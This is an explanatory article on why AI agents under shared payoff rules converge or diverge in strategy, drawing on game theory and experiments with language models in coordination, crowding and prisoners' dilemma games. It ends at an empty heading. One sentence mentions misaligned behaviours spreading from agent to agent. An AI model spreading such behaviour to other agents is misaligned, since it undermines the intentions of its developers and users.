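# Convergence of AI Agents' Strategies under a Shared Payoff Structure

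## What convergence under shared payoffs means

Convergence under a shared payoff structure is the tendency of separate agents to behave alike, or to settle into a lasting pattern, because the same rules determine their rewards and penalties. An agent here is a program that chooses actions to achieve a goal. It may set prices for a shop, route lorries or place orders on an exchange. Even if rival companies built the agents in quite different ways, the exchange matches everyone's orders by the same procedure, and a traffic jam delays every lorry in it. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

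The subject matters more in practice as companies set more agents to work together. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic describes agents working in shared codebases and markets, and expects some institutions to become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers have mostly tested their systems in isolation. Such tests are a poor guide to how an agent will behave once its payoff depends on many other agents.

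### Games, strategies and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function. Suppose two delivery firms each have an AI agent that picks the northern or the southern road every morning. The agents are the players. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent, such as minutes saved. The payoff structure is the rule that determines each agent's payoff from both agents' choices.

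A strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation the agent may face. "Go north" is an action, while "go north unless the radio reports an accident" is a strategy. If an agent chooses only once and learns nothing beforehand, its strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy includes chance, such as tossing a coin and going north on heads. Its payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

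An agent's best response is the strategy that earns it the most, given what the others do. If the roads are narrow and the rival lorry has gone north, the best response is to go south. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the others, so none gains by changing its strategy alone. For two agents with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair of strategies (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every strategy a′ available to the first agent, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every strategy b′ available to the second. On the narrow roads, the lorries are in equilibrium when one goes north and the other goes south.

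Some games have an equilibrium only if players can choose at random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the loser always wishes they had chosen differently. The equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. Many games have several, and an equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

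### One rule, different interests

Agents under the same payoff rule can want opposite outcomes, as when two agents both want a prize that only one can win. Hammond and colleagues call such objectives symmetric because swapping the agents' names changes nothing, even though one agent's win is the other's loss. Teammates who can only win the prize together have identical preferences over outcomes. Most real encounters fall between these extremes. From here on, a shared payoff structure requires only that agents be under the same rule, not that they want the same outcomes.

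Identical preferences do not make agents interchangeable either. In *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang and Lawry (2026) propose an exact test for this. The test swaps two agents, relabels their actions and observations to fit, and checks whether every possible joint plan keeps its value. Agents that pass belong to the same type. Wang and Lawry show that agents with a common reward can still belong to different types. For example, a lookout and a driver who win or lose together might be different types because they see and do different things.

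### Three payoff shapes

Much of what follows uses three small tables. Rows show one agent's choice and columns show the other's. The first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, and the second is the column agent's.

In a coordination game, agents earn more by choosing the same thing. Two self-driving cars that meet on a road are safe if both keep left or both keep right:

| | Left | Right |
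|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are equilibria, and the payoffs provide no basis for choosing between them. In other coordination games, one equilibrium is better for everyone. The encyclopedia's example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters who cooperate catch a deer, worth 2 to each, while a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 for certain. Hunting hares is still an equilibrium, because a hunter would get nothing by switching to deer alone.

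A crowding game reverses the reward: a choice pays less the more agents make it. Here two agents each send a job to one of two servers, and a server that receives both jobs fails:

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| **Server A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Server B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini et al., 2026) calls this two-player version a coordinated divergence game and illustrates it with a hiring example. Two firms' AI agents screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different documents, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive. If both read the same one, the figure drops to 69%, because they then make the same mistakes.

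In a social dilemma, each agent's own best choice leaves all of them worse off. Two agents share a data service that slows down under heavy use, and each can hold back or flood it with requests. The payoffs are those of the prisoners' dilemma, the standard example:

| | Hold back | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Flood** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent holds back, flooding earns 3 and holding back earns 2. If the other agent floods, flooding earns 1 and holding back earns 0. Both agents therefore flood and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 2 if both had held back.

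### How agents differ

Agents in the same environment can differ in four ways that matter for convergence: model, learning method, objective and information. The model is the trained system that turns inputs into choices, such as Claude or Gemini. The learning method is how the agent adjusts to results. The objective is what the agent tries to maximise, such as profit or market share. Information is what the agent can observe, such as every rival's bid or only the total.

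Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, draw similar lines more formally. In their scheme two agents differ in objective if their reward functions diverge in any situation, in observation if the same state of the world can look different to them, and in policy if the same observation can lead them to act differently. Differences of model and learning method appear as differences of policy. (Two further categories concern how the environment changes an agent and how an agent changes the environment, which matter more for robots with different bodies.)

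Of the four, only the objective changes the payoffs an agent acts on. If a different model runs one of the agents in the server game, the payoffs in the table and the best response stay the same, though the new model may find that response sooner, later or never. An agent with a different objective is in effect playing a different game.

For example, two agents in an auction bid for a resource, and each pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If the whole resource is worth 2 to either agent, an agent that bids x against the other's y earns 2x/(x + y) − x. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5. If both had bid 0.1, each would still have received half the resource but earned 0.9.

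*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) ran this auction with agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. When prompted to maximize profit in the current round only, the agents reached the Nash equilibrium. When prompted to maximize total profit over ten rounds and told that low bids on both sides would help everyone, two agents lowered their bids and reached the outcome with the highest joint payoff. The second prompt nearly dictated that result, so the experiment is better evidence that instructions can change the game than that language models cooperate without being prompted to.

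Yao and colleagues model the change as a new payoff function. The agent maximises its own payoff plus θ times its estimate of the other's, minus a penalty for acting differently from the other. Without the penalty, and if the estimates are right, two agents with the same θ each bid (1 − θ)/2 in equilibrium, so their bids fall from 0.5 towards zero as θ rises from 0 to 1. If only one agent gives weight to the other's payoff, with θ = 0.5, it bids about 0.22 against the other's 0.44 and receives a third of the resource, even though the auction rules are the same for both.

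The discount factor, the weight an agent puts on future rewards, is a borderline case. Hu and colleagues class it as a feature of the algorithm, but for convergence it works more like an objective, since an agent that ignores future rewards can have quite different best responses in a repeated game from one that values them.

Agents with the same payoffs can still fail to coordinate if they differ in other ways, such as the conventions they have learned. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on driving conventions from different countries. One learned to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as in the United States, and the other by moving left, as in India. Both models aimed to clear a path for an ambulance, but they failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the base models without this training.

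Learning methods can have a comparable effect. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) reports experiments with auctions of the kind just described, in which some agents played a best response each round and others followed different learning algorithms. These mixed groups did not appear to settle at the equilibrium of the one-round game, though their average payoffs could be slightly above or below the equilibrium level. Information also matters. Yao and colleagues found that, in larger groups, agents that saw only the total of all actions did not approach the efficient outcomes that agents reached when they could see each rival's action.

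### Two senses of convergence

Researchers use the word "converge" in two senses. *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* (2025), a study of AI agents that devise trading strategies, uses it to mean that the agents' strategies become more alike. By month 21, the average correlation between agents' strategies in finance had reached 0.74 to 0.80. Yao and colleagues use it to mean that a group reaches an equilibrium, where no agent has reason to change its strategy.

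In the road example, matching actions and equilibrium go together, since neither driver gains by switching when both keep to the same side. In the crowding table, when both agents use Server A, each would gain by leaving, so matching actions are not an equilibrium. Once one has moved to Server B, neither gains by moving again, so they are in equilibrium while acting differently. The agents need not differ in any way that explains which server each uses. They pass Wang and Lawry's test for a single type, and swapping their servers gives another equilibrium. With n servers, the game has n(n − 1) equilibria of this kind, and the agents use different servers in all of them.

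Agents with identical strategies can still act differently if those strategies involve chance. If both agents pick a server by coin toss, neither can do better by changing alone, so this too is an equilibrium, but their actions differ half of the time. Each earns 1/2 on average, whereas each would earn 1 if they settled on different servers. With n servers the average rises to (n − 1)/n, or 4/5 with five. Copies of one program that uses no randomness always collide when given the same input and earn nothing, as Ballestero and colleagues note, while in a coordination game the same copies earn the maximum. Anyone who claims that agents have become alike therefore has to specify whether they mean actions or strategies. Stability, meaning whether a group returns to its resting point after a disturbance, is a separate property.

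### Three causes of similar behaviour

Agents may act alike because the payoffs reward it, because they share an origin, or because they copy one another. Developers train many language models on similar text and build them to similar designs, and some agents run on the same model. Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for similarity that exists without any reward, and "strategic monoculture" for similarity that agents raise or lower in response to rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misaligned ideas and behaviours (those at odds with what an agent's developers or users intend) that spread from agent to agent.

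These are hard to tell apart in the case of the trading agents. Agents that worked in isolation became as similar as agents that communicated or saw one another's rankings, so copying cannot explain the similarity. *Market-Dependent Communication in Multi-Agent Alpha Generation* attributes it to the structure of the market, which moved money towards whatever had earned high returns. But all the agents had identical data and the same library of functions for building strategies, which could produce similar strategies even without a reward. Separating the causes requires an experiment that changes the reward and keeps the agents the same.

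Whether the payoffs outweigh the differences between agents probably depends on which of the three tables they face. In the social dilemma, flooding earns more whatever the other agent does, so any agent that pursues its own payoff and can work out the table will flood, whoever built it. In the coordination game, the payoffs reward a match without determining which one, so training can influence which option the agents choose or, as with the ambulances, prevent any match. In the crowding game, agents that keep choosing the same server do so despite their payoffs, so something else must be the cause.

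## Telling payoff-driven similarity from built-in similarity

Researchers can test what the payoffs contribute by changing the reward while keeping the agents the same. If the agents become more alike when the reward favours matching, and less alike when it penalises matching, the payoffs caused the change. Researchers can also change the agents while keeping the payoffs the same, in which case any difference in behaviour comes from the agents.

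### The same agents under different rewards

Ballestero and colleagues kept the agents fixed and changed the rewards. They gave 16 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, and 301 people three versions of 12 open questions, such as naming any city or any colour. In the picking version, subjects only had to give a valid answer. In the coordination version, they were offered a reward for giving the same answer as another subject, and in the divergence version, for giving a different one. Models were matched with models and people with people. Each model answered every question 50 times per version, for 28,800 queries in all, and each query started afresh so that no model could copy another's answer. People played for a one-dollar bonus, while models were only told that there would be a reward.

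The measure of similarity is the agreement rate, the chance that two independently drawn answers are the same. If a model gives N valid answers to a question, and mᵣ of them are the answer r, its agreement rate with a copy of itself is

A = Σᵣ (mᵣ / N) × (mᵣ − 1) / (N − 1)

The sum covers every distinct answer, and the 1s are subtracted because a response cannot be paired with itself. If a model names Paris 30 times out of 50 and Tokyo the other 20 times, its agreement rate is (30/50)(29/49) + (20/50)(19/49), or about 51%. For two different models, the formula multiplies each answer's share of one model's responses by its share of the other's and adds the products. If the reward is worth 1, an agent's average payoff is A in the coordination game and 1 − A in the divergence game.

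Agreement in the picking version measures primary monoculture, and the rise or fall from that level in the other two versions measures strategic monoculture. Averaged over the 12 questions, the agreement rates were:

| | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Models, each with a copy of itself** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Pairs of different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |
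| **Claude 4 Sonnet with a copy** | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| **Gemma 3 27B with a copy** | 92% | 92% | 93% |

With no reward, two copies of a model agreed about four times as often as two people did. Rewards then moved both groups in the expected direction, so the models showed both primary monoculture (built-in similarity) and strategic monoculture (payoff-driven similarity). When copies would have earned more by differing, they agreed less often than with no reward but still gave the same answer 27% of the time.

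The averages hide large differences between models. When Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could pick freely, it gave one or two different answers to each question. When it was rewarded for differing, it gave about 11, and its agreement rate fell from 89% to 26%. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, gave one or two answers whatever the reward. It had the highest score of all 16 models in the coordination game, so it might seem the most skilled at coordinating to anyone who saw only that game. But in the divergence game, two copies of it earned the reward 7% of the time. A high agreement rate when matching is rewarded is therefore weak evidence that the payoffs produced the agreement.

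Oddly, Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement rate fell by ten points when matching was rewarded. Part of the reason may be that the coordination and divergence versions told the models to think thoroughly, while the picking version did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking version for 14 of the models, copies agreed 45% of the time instead of 57%. Against this lower baseline, a reward for matching raises agreement by about 28 points rather than 14, and a reward for differing lowers it by about 19 rather than 31. Both effects keep their direction, but their sizes depend a good deal on how the no-reward version is worded.

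The models' answers are further evidence that they respond to the reward. An agent trying to match its partner can guess what the partner would have said anyway, or it can choose an answer that stands out as a meeting point, as the Eiffel Tower does for two people who have to find each other in Paris. Asked for any positive number, the models picked 1 only 5.8% of the time. When they were rewarded for matching, they picked it 78.8% of the time, which they would not have done if they were merely repeating their favourite number.

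### Which differences between agents matter

Different models agreed less than copies did in all three versions, but more than people did. Models from several developers therefore share some of the built-in similarity, probably because they train on much of the same text. Pairs that agreed often when picking freely also tended to agree often under both kinds of reward, which suggests that built-in similarity carries over into strategic play.

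Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output, similarly affects agreement whether the goal is to match or to differ. Ballestero and colleagues ran ten of the models at the highest and lowest temperatures available. The highest setting lowered agreement in all three versions, and the lowest raised it in all three. Turning up the temperature to make agents differ therefore also makes them worse at matching. Even at the extremes, models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

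The researchers also asked models to answer as particular people, using the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. These personas made the results more like those of people, but the models remained much worse than people at differing. Among pairs of different models, personas reduced agreement when the task rewarded matching and did not help when it rewarded differing.

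Telling models about their partner had little effect on how often they agreed. Models told they faced an identical copy agreed 1.7 points more when matching was rewarded and 2 points less when differing was rewarded. Telling them they faced a person changed the results by about a point. The models' written reasoning did change to fit the partner described, so they had taken in the information, but it improved their results very little.

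The models were also capable of differing more often. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were only told to differ. Models in the divergence game often wrote in their reasoning that they planned to choose something obscure. That plan makes sense against a stranger, but a copy may follow the same reasoning to the same obscure answer.

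### The same payoffs with different agents

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, held the payoffs fixed and varied the models. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which language models played one another and a set of simple programs. Agents earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. All the models received identical prompts, including the probability that the match would end after each round.

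That probability determines whether cooperating can earn as many points as defecting. Suppose the partner cooperates until it meets a defection and then defects for the rest of the match. An agent that always cooperates can expect 3/p points, and one that always defects can expect 5 + (1 − p)/p. Cooperating is at least as good exactly when p is 1/2 or less.

When a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 88%. At 25%, the figures were 77% and 87%. At 75%, where cooperation no longer yields the higher payoff, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 96%. An observer who had seen only the long matches would have thought the two models were alike.

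Similar actions can also come from different strategies. In one tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku all cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves. But after cooperating while its opponent defected, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such response patterns "strategic fingerprints". These differences had little effect on the overall rates because most rounds ended in mutual cooperation, after which all three models nearly always cooperated again.

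These models are old, and the researchers ran each tournament only once. Successful agents also multiplied from one phase to the next, so the models did not always meet the same mix of opponents. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer and older models from seven developers on 38 games. Coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85 and competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38, but cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

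A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or generation. But a developer's models can change style from one release to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 to 57% in Gemini 3. If a company upgrades its agent, the new version may therefore play quite differently even when the rules stay the same.

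In Affonso's comparison, nine of the larger models faced only fixed programs, once per combination, while the other 16 also played one another, so some differences between models may reflect their opponents. This does not affect the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, because both were in the group of 16.

### When only the units change

Holding the payoffs fixed is hard because language models can react to how a prompt presents them. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change any best response or equilibrium, just as quoting prices in pence rather than pounds does not change which shop is cheaper. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' behavior also stays the same. Five models each played ten-round prisoners' dilemmas against copies of themselves. The researchers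 ran 10,000 games in five languages, multiplying the payoffs, stated as penalties, by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000.

If the models had responded only to incentives, their cooperation rates would have stayed level across the ten scales. Instead, the rates ranged from 27% to 91% for Grok 4.20, from 44% to 68% for GPT-5.4 Nano, from 68% to 87% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from 40% to 49% for Qwen3 235B, and from 37% to 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to test whether chance could explain this variation, and for every model the shuffled data very rarely varied as much as the real data. The direction of the change also differed between models. Grok mostly defected when the numbers were tiny and mostly cooperated at ordinary sizes, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew.

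The effect of instructions also depended on the units. Each agent's prompt described it either as cooperative or as selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when described as selfish. For Claude and Gemini, this reversed at larger scales. Han and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that small decimals are rare in training text and that the prompt's story of a criminal interrogation stayed the same while the penalties changed, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

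This complicates any test that changes the payoffs, since a model may change its behaviour when the numbers change even if its incentives stay the same. Better evidence comes from changing which action is rewarded and checking whether behaviour shifts as predicted. Ballestero and colleagues did this by rewarding matches in one version and differences in another, without payoff numbers that could themselves affect the models' behaviour.

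### Payoffs on paper and payoffs acted on

Agents may also care about something the payoff table leaves out. Many of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told so. An agent that counts only its own points has no reason to cooperate in the tenth round of a prisoners' dilemma, because nobody can punish it afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds. It may have failed to reason about the ending, as Affonso acknowledges, or it may have valued something besides its own score.

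Yao and colleagues' proposed payoff function makes the second possibility precise by adding θ times the other agent's estimated payoff to an agent's own. In a single round with the payoffs above, and without their penalty for acting differently, cooperating with a partner that cooperates is worth 3 + 3θ and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates if θ is above 2/3. Against a partner that defects, cooperating is worth 5θ and defecting is worth 1 + θ, so the agent cooperates if θ is above 1/4. The game is therefore no longer a dilemma for an agent with θ above 2/3, because cooperating is better whatever its partner does.

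However, no constant weight on the opponent's payoff fits Claude Opus 4.6's behavior. The model cooperated in only 4.5% of the rounds that followed an opponent's defection, whereas an agent with a fixed θ above 2/3 would have kept cooperating. If the model does give weight to the opponent's payoff, that weight must depend on how the opponent behaves.

Yao and colleagues found this kind of dependence when two agents built on Gemini Pro played as rival producers. Each chose a quantity, x₁ or x₂, and earned its quantity times (15 − x₁ − x₂). In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If both produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. The agents did not know each other's payoffs, and in its written reasoning each assumed that its rival's payoffs resembled its own.

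Both agents started at 5. In round two, the first agent cut its output to 4 while the second stayed at 5. The researchers then worked out which θ would make each choice optimal. Producing one more unit changes the first agent's own profit by 15 − 2x₁ − x₂ and reduces the rival's by x₂, so

θ₁ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

For the choice in round two, this gives (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. The second agent soon cut its output too, and by round five both produced 3.75, giving θ = 1. When the researchers made the rival raise its output to 5.625, the remaining agent went back up to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the rival cut its output sharply. Towards the end of a ten-round game the restraint faded, with θ at 0.6 in round nine and 0 in round ten.

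A weight that grows when the rival reciprocates and disappears when no future rounds remain looks more like a way to earn more over ten rounds than concern for the rival. The calculation cannot show which it is, because it derives a weight from each choice and so can fit almost any choice. It also sets the penalty for acting differently to zero in the opening rounds, and a positive penalty would give other values of θ. Still, an observer who works out the equilibrium from the payoff table alone may be analysing a different game from the one the agents are playing.

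### Evidence from trading

Researchers cannot reset a real market's payoffs for an experiment, but they can look for events that change the traders' tools while leaving the market's rules alone. Such a study is a natural experiment, because the researchers did not arrange the event. Ballestero and colleagues cite one, *When AI Fails* by Cao, Wang and Yang (2026), as field evidence that access to generative AI produced monoculture in the cryptocurrency market.

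*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) takes a similar approach to individual investors, using unexpected ChatGPT outages. It attributes the herding to many people's reliance on one central system rather than to imitation. Investors' separate mistakes normally tend to cancel out. If they all consult the same system, they may make the same mistake at the same time, and the risk then spreads to the whole market.

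Natural experiments of this kind can identify a shared tool as a cause of similar trading. An exchange matches orders by the same rules whether or not a chatbot is working, so if trades become less alike when the chatbot fails, the rules cannot explain the difference. This change points to common origin, the field counterpart of primary monoculture. It is not evidence of strategic monoculture, because the reward for trading like others did not change. It remains unclear whether the tool gives everyone the same opinion or helps everyone react faster to the same profitable news, in which case the payoffs also contribute to the similarity. It is also hard to rule out that some investors copy others who use the tool. The traders in these studies are people with access to AI, so the evidence bears only indirectly on agents that trade by themselves.

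## When the payoffs leave only one outcome

Payoffs constrain dissimilar agents most when they rule out every outcome but one. Differences in model or learning method may then affect how quickly the agents reach that outcome, but not where they end up. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) identifies a large class of economic games in which this can happen. Its argument requires no particular way of learning, only that agents stop using strategies that are bad whatever the others do, and then strategies that become bad once those are gone.

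### Eliminating dominated strategies

A strategy is dominated if another strategy earns the agent more whatever the other agents do. In the data-service game, holding back is dominated because flooding earns one point more against either choice.

Removing dominated strategies can make other strategies dominated, because some are worth choosing only against an opponent that plays badly. Repeated elimination means removing every dominated strategy, checking what remains, and repeating until no dominated strategies are left. Strategies that belong to a Nash equilibrium always survive.

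Suppose two sellers have no costs and each sets a price from 0 to 6. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 12 − 2p + q units, so it earns p(12 − 2p + q). This profit rises with p until p = 3 + q/4 and falls after that, so that price is the seller's best response to q.

Since the rival's price is between 0 and 6, the best response is always between 3 and 4.5. A price of 3 therefore beats every lower price. For example, it earns 2 + q more than a price of 2. Likewise, 4.5 beats every higher price. The first round of elimination leaves the range [3, 4.5].

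A price of 3.5 survives this round because it is the best response to a rival price of 2, which this round eliminates. Against the remaining prices, from 3 to 4.5, the best responses run from 3.75 to 4.125, and 3.75 always earns more than 3.5. The second round therefore leaves [3.75, 4.125], and the third leaves about [3.94, 4.03]. Each round cuts the range to a quarter of its previous width, and only a price of 4 survives every round, with each seller earning 32.

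### Different learners, same price

The sellers don't have to work through this elimination themselves. Milgrom and Roberts showed that learners reach the same result if they are "adaptive", which is a weak condition. Learning is adaptive if, for any date T, each agent eventually chooses only strategies that it can justify by what the others have done since T, or strategies that lie between justifiable ones. An agent can justify a strategy if no single alternative would have earned more against every combination of actions within the range of the others' play since T.

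For the two sellers, let L and H be the lowest and highest prices the rival has charged since time T. An adaptive seller must eventually keep its own price between 3 + L/4 and 3 + H/4. This must hold for every T, so old prices cannot influence the seller forever.

All prices start between 0 and 6, so adaptive sellers eventually keep their prices between 3 and 4.5. If T is set after that point, each seller's rival has priced only within that range since T, so both sellers eventually keep their prices between 3.75 and 4.125. Each round of elimination corresponds to a later date in the learning process.

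Suppose seller A always plays the best response to B's last price, while B plays the best response to the average of all A's past prices. A starts at 0 and B at 6:

| Round | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 6 |
| **2** | 4.50 | 3.00 |
| **3** | 3.75 | 3.56 |
| **4** | 3.89 | 3.69 |
| **5** | 3.92 | 3.76 |
| **10** | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| **100** | 4.00 | 3.99 |

A comes within 0.1 of the equilibrium by round 5, and B by round 12. B is slower because its average still includes A's opening price of 0, though that price counts for less each round. Someone who watched only the first few rounds might conclude that the two programs had different pricing policies.

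Adaptive learning also includes Bayesian learning, in which an agent uses the rules of probability to update its beliefs about its rivals. It excludes a seller that always charges 5. It also excludes two sellers that each copy the other's last price, because if they started at 0 and 6, they would swap those prices forever, even though neither is a best response to any price a rival could charge.

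Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, extended the result to games in general. They showed that adaptive learners eventually play only strategies that survive repeated elimination of dominated strategies. How much this restricts behaviour depends on the game. In matching pennies no strategy is dominated, so the result allows any behaviour.

Agents can also take different actions when only one outcome survives. If seller A pays 1 for each unit, its best response rises to 3.5 + q/4, and the sellers settle at prices of about 4.53 for A and 4.13 for the other seller. The payoffs still determine both prices, which differ because the sellers have different costs.

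### When a higher action invites a higher action

The two sellers play a game of strategic complements, in which a higher action by one agent raises the others' best responses. When one seller raises its price by one unit, the other's best response rises by a quarter of a unit. Milgrom and Roberts give many other examples, including arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology. A manufacturer, for instance, may gain more from using a technical standard when more of the other manufacturers use it.

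In these games, the lowest and highest strategies that survive elimination are Nash equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, the two are the same, and every adaptive learner must approach it. Milgrom and Roberts proved that price competition has only one equilibrium under several standard models of demand, including the linear kind used above. Roughly, each seller's own price must have more effect than all its rivals' prices combined on its incentive to raise its price further. In the example, a seller's own price has four times the effect of its rival's.

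If several equilibria remain, the theorem gives only a range. Suppose two agents search for each other to trade, and each chooses an effort from 0 to 4. An agent with effort x earns xy − x³/3 if its partner's effort is y, so its best response is √y. The first round of elimination removes every effort above 2, the second removes every effort above about 1.41, and further rounds bring the upper limit toward 1. The lower limit stays at 0, because an agent does best to make no effort if its partner makes none.

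Both 0 and 1 are equilibria. At 1 each agent earns 2/3, and at 0 each earns nothing. The theorem guarantees that adaptive agents will end up between 0 and 1, but not that they will reach 1, where they earn more. In the driving game the theorem rules out nothing, since keeping left and keeping right are both equilibria.

The same problem can arise when agents have the same payoff. Milgrom and Roberts consider a firm in which every manager's payoff is the firm's profit and the managers' decisions reinforce one another. Adaptive managers reach the firm's best plan without explicit coordination if there is only one equilibrium, but they can get stuck at a worse one if there are several. The same mathematics would apply to a team of AI agents with a common reward.

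### Traders that choose at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much a market's rules can achieve when the traders don't learn. Their programs chose prices at random in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post offers, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. In one version, the rules stopped buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. With that restriction, the programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains from trade.

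The theorem does not explain this result because random traders do not adapt. The rules prevent trades at a loss and favour buyers who can bid high and sellers who can accept low prices. The traders' bids and offers stay random, so their behaviour never settles. Gode and Sunder's result is therefore evidence that market rules can produce an orderly overall outcome even when agents act randomly, not that agents become alike.

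Cliff and Bruten (1997) replied in *Zero Is Not Enough* that random traders' prices come close to the equilibrium only under favourable conditions, such as when supply and demand are roughly mirror images. If every buyer values a good at 100, every seller can produce it for 20, and there are more sellers than buyers, competition among sellers should push the price down to 20. Random traders instead trade at prices scattered between 20 and 100. They still capture all the gains once every buyer has bought, because each trade creates a gain of 80 whatever its price. High efficiency is therefore weak evidence that prices have reached equilibrium. Cliff and Bruten found that traders needed some ability to adjust, but a simple rule for changing their profit margins was enough.

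### The guessing game

In the number-guessing game that economists call a beauty contest, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Even if everyone chose 100, the target would be only 66.7, so higher guesses make no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 29.6 and so on down to zero. It takes 12 steps for the upper limit to drop below 1, whereas in the pricing example three steps bring the whole range within 0.1.

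Few people follow this reasoning to the end. Their first guesses cluster around 37, as Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, notes. A common way to describe this is by levels of reasoning. A level-0 player does not think strategically and guesses 50 on average, a level-1 player responds to that with 33, and a level-2 player responds to 33 with 22. Affonso converts a guess g into a level with the formula

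k = log(g/50) / log(2/3)

A guess of 37 corresponds to a level of about 0.7. Teo cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) in which language models went further, guessing around 18, or about level 2.5. Their guesses were closer to the equilibrium than people's, but reasoning further doesn't always win. In a large group of people who average 37, the target is about 25, so a guess of zero does worse than one of 18. The best guess depends on how far the other players reason, at least until repeated play gives them a chance to adjust.

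Affonso's data include pairs of different models as well as pairs of copies. The games included two beauty contests, one with a target of two-thirds of the average guess and the other with a target of half the average. The 25 models' scores for strategic depth ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, a much narrower range than their scores for cooperation. In three comparisons between a model and a version or close relative built to reason at length, the latter scored higher.

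This suggests that models from different developers have broadly similar skill at such reasoning. It is not direct evidence that mixed groups converge on zero, because the scores combine results from the beauty contests and other games, and Affonso does not report the individual guesses. The contests were also probably the easier two-player kind, since he matched models in pairs. With two players, the lower number always wins, so zero is never a worse choice than any other. With more players, no guess has this guarantee. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses the two-player contest to identify people who recognise that zero is never worse, and larger contests to study how beliefs about opponents affect people's choices.

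The theorem also doesn't quite cover the beauty contest. A guess of 80 never does better than one of 66.7, but it doesn't always do worse, because both may lose. Economists call such a strategy weakly dominated. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) shows that learning need not eliminate weakly dominated strategies. Rational agents may try them to learn how others play, and may never collect enough data to rule them out.

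### Where the prediction fails

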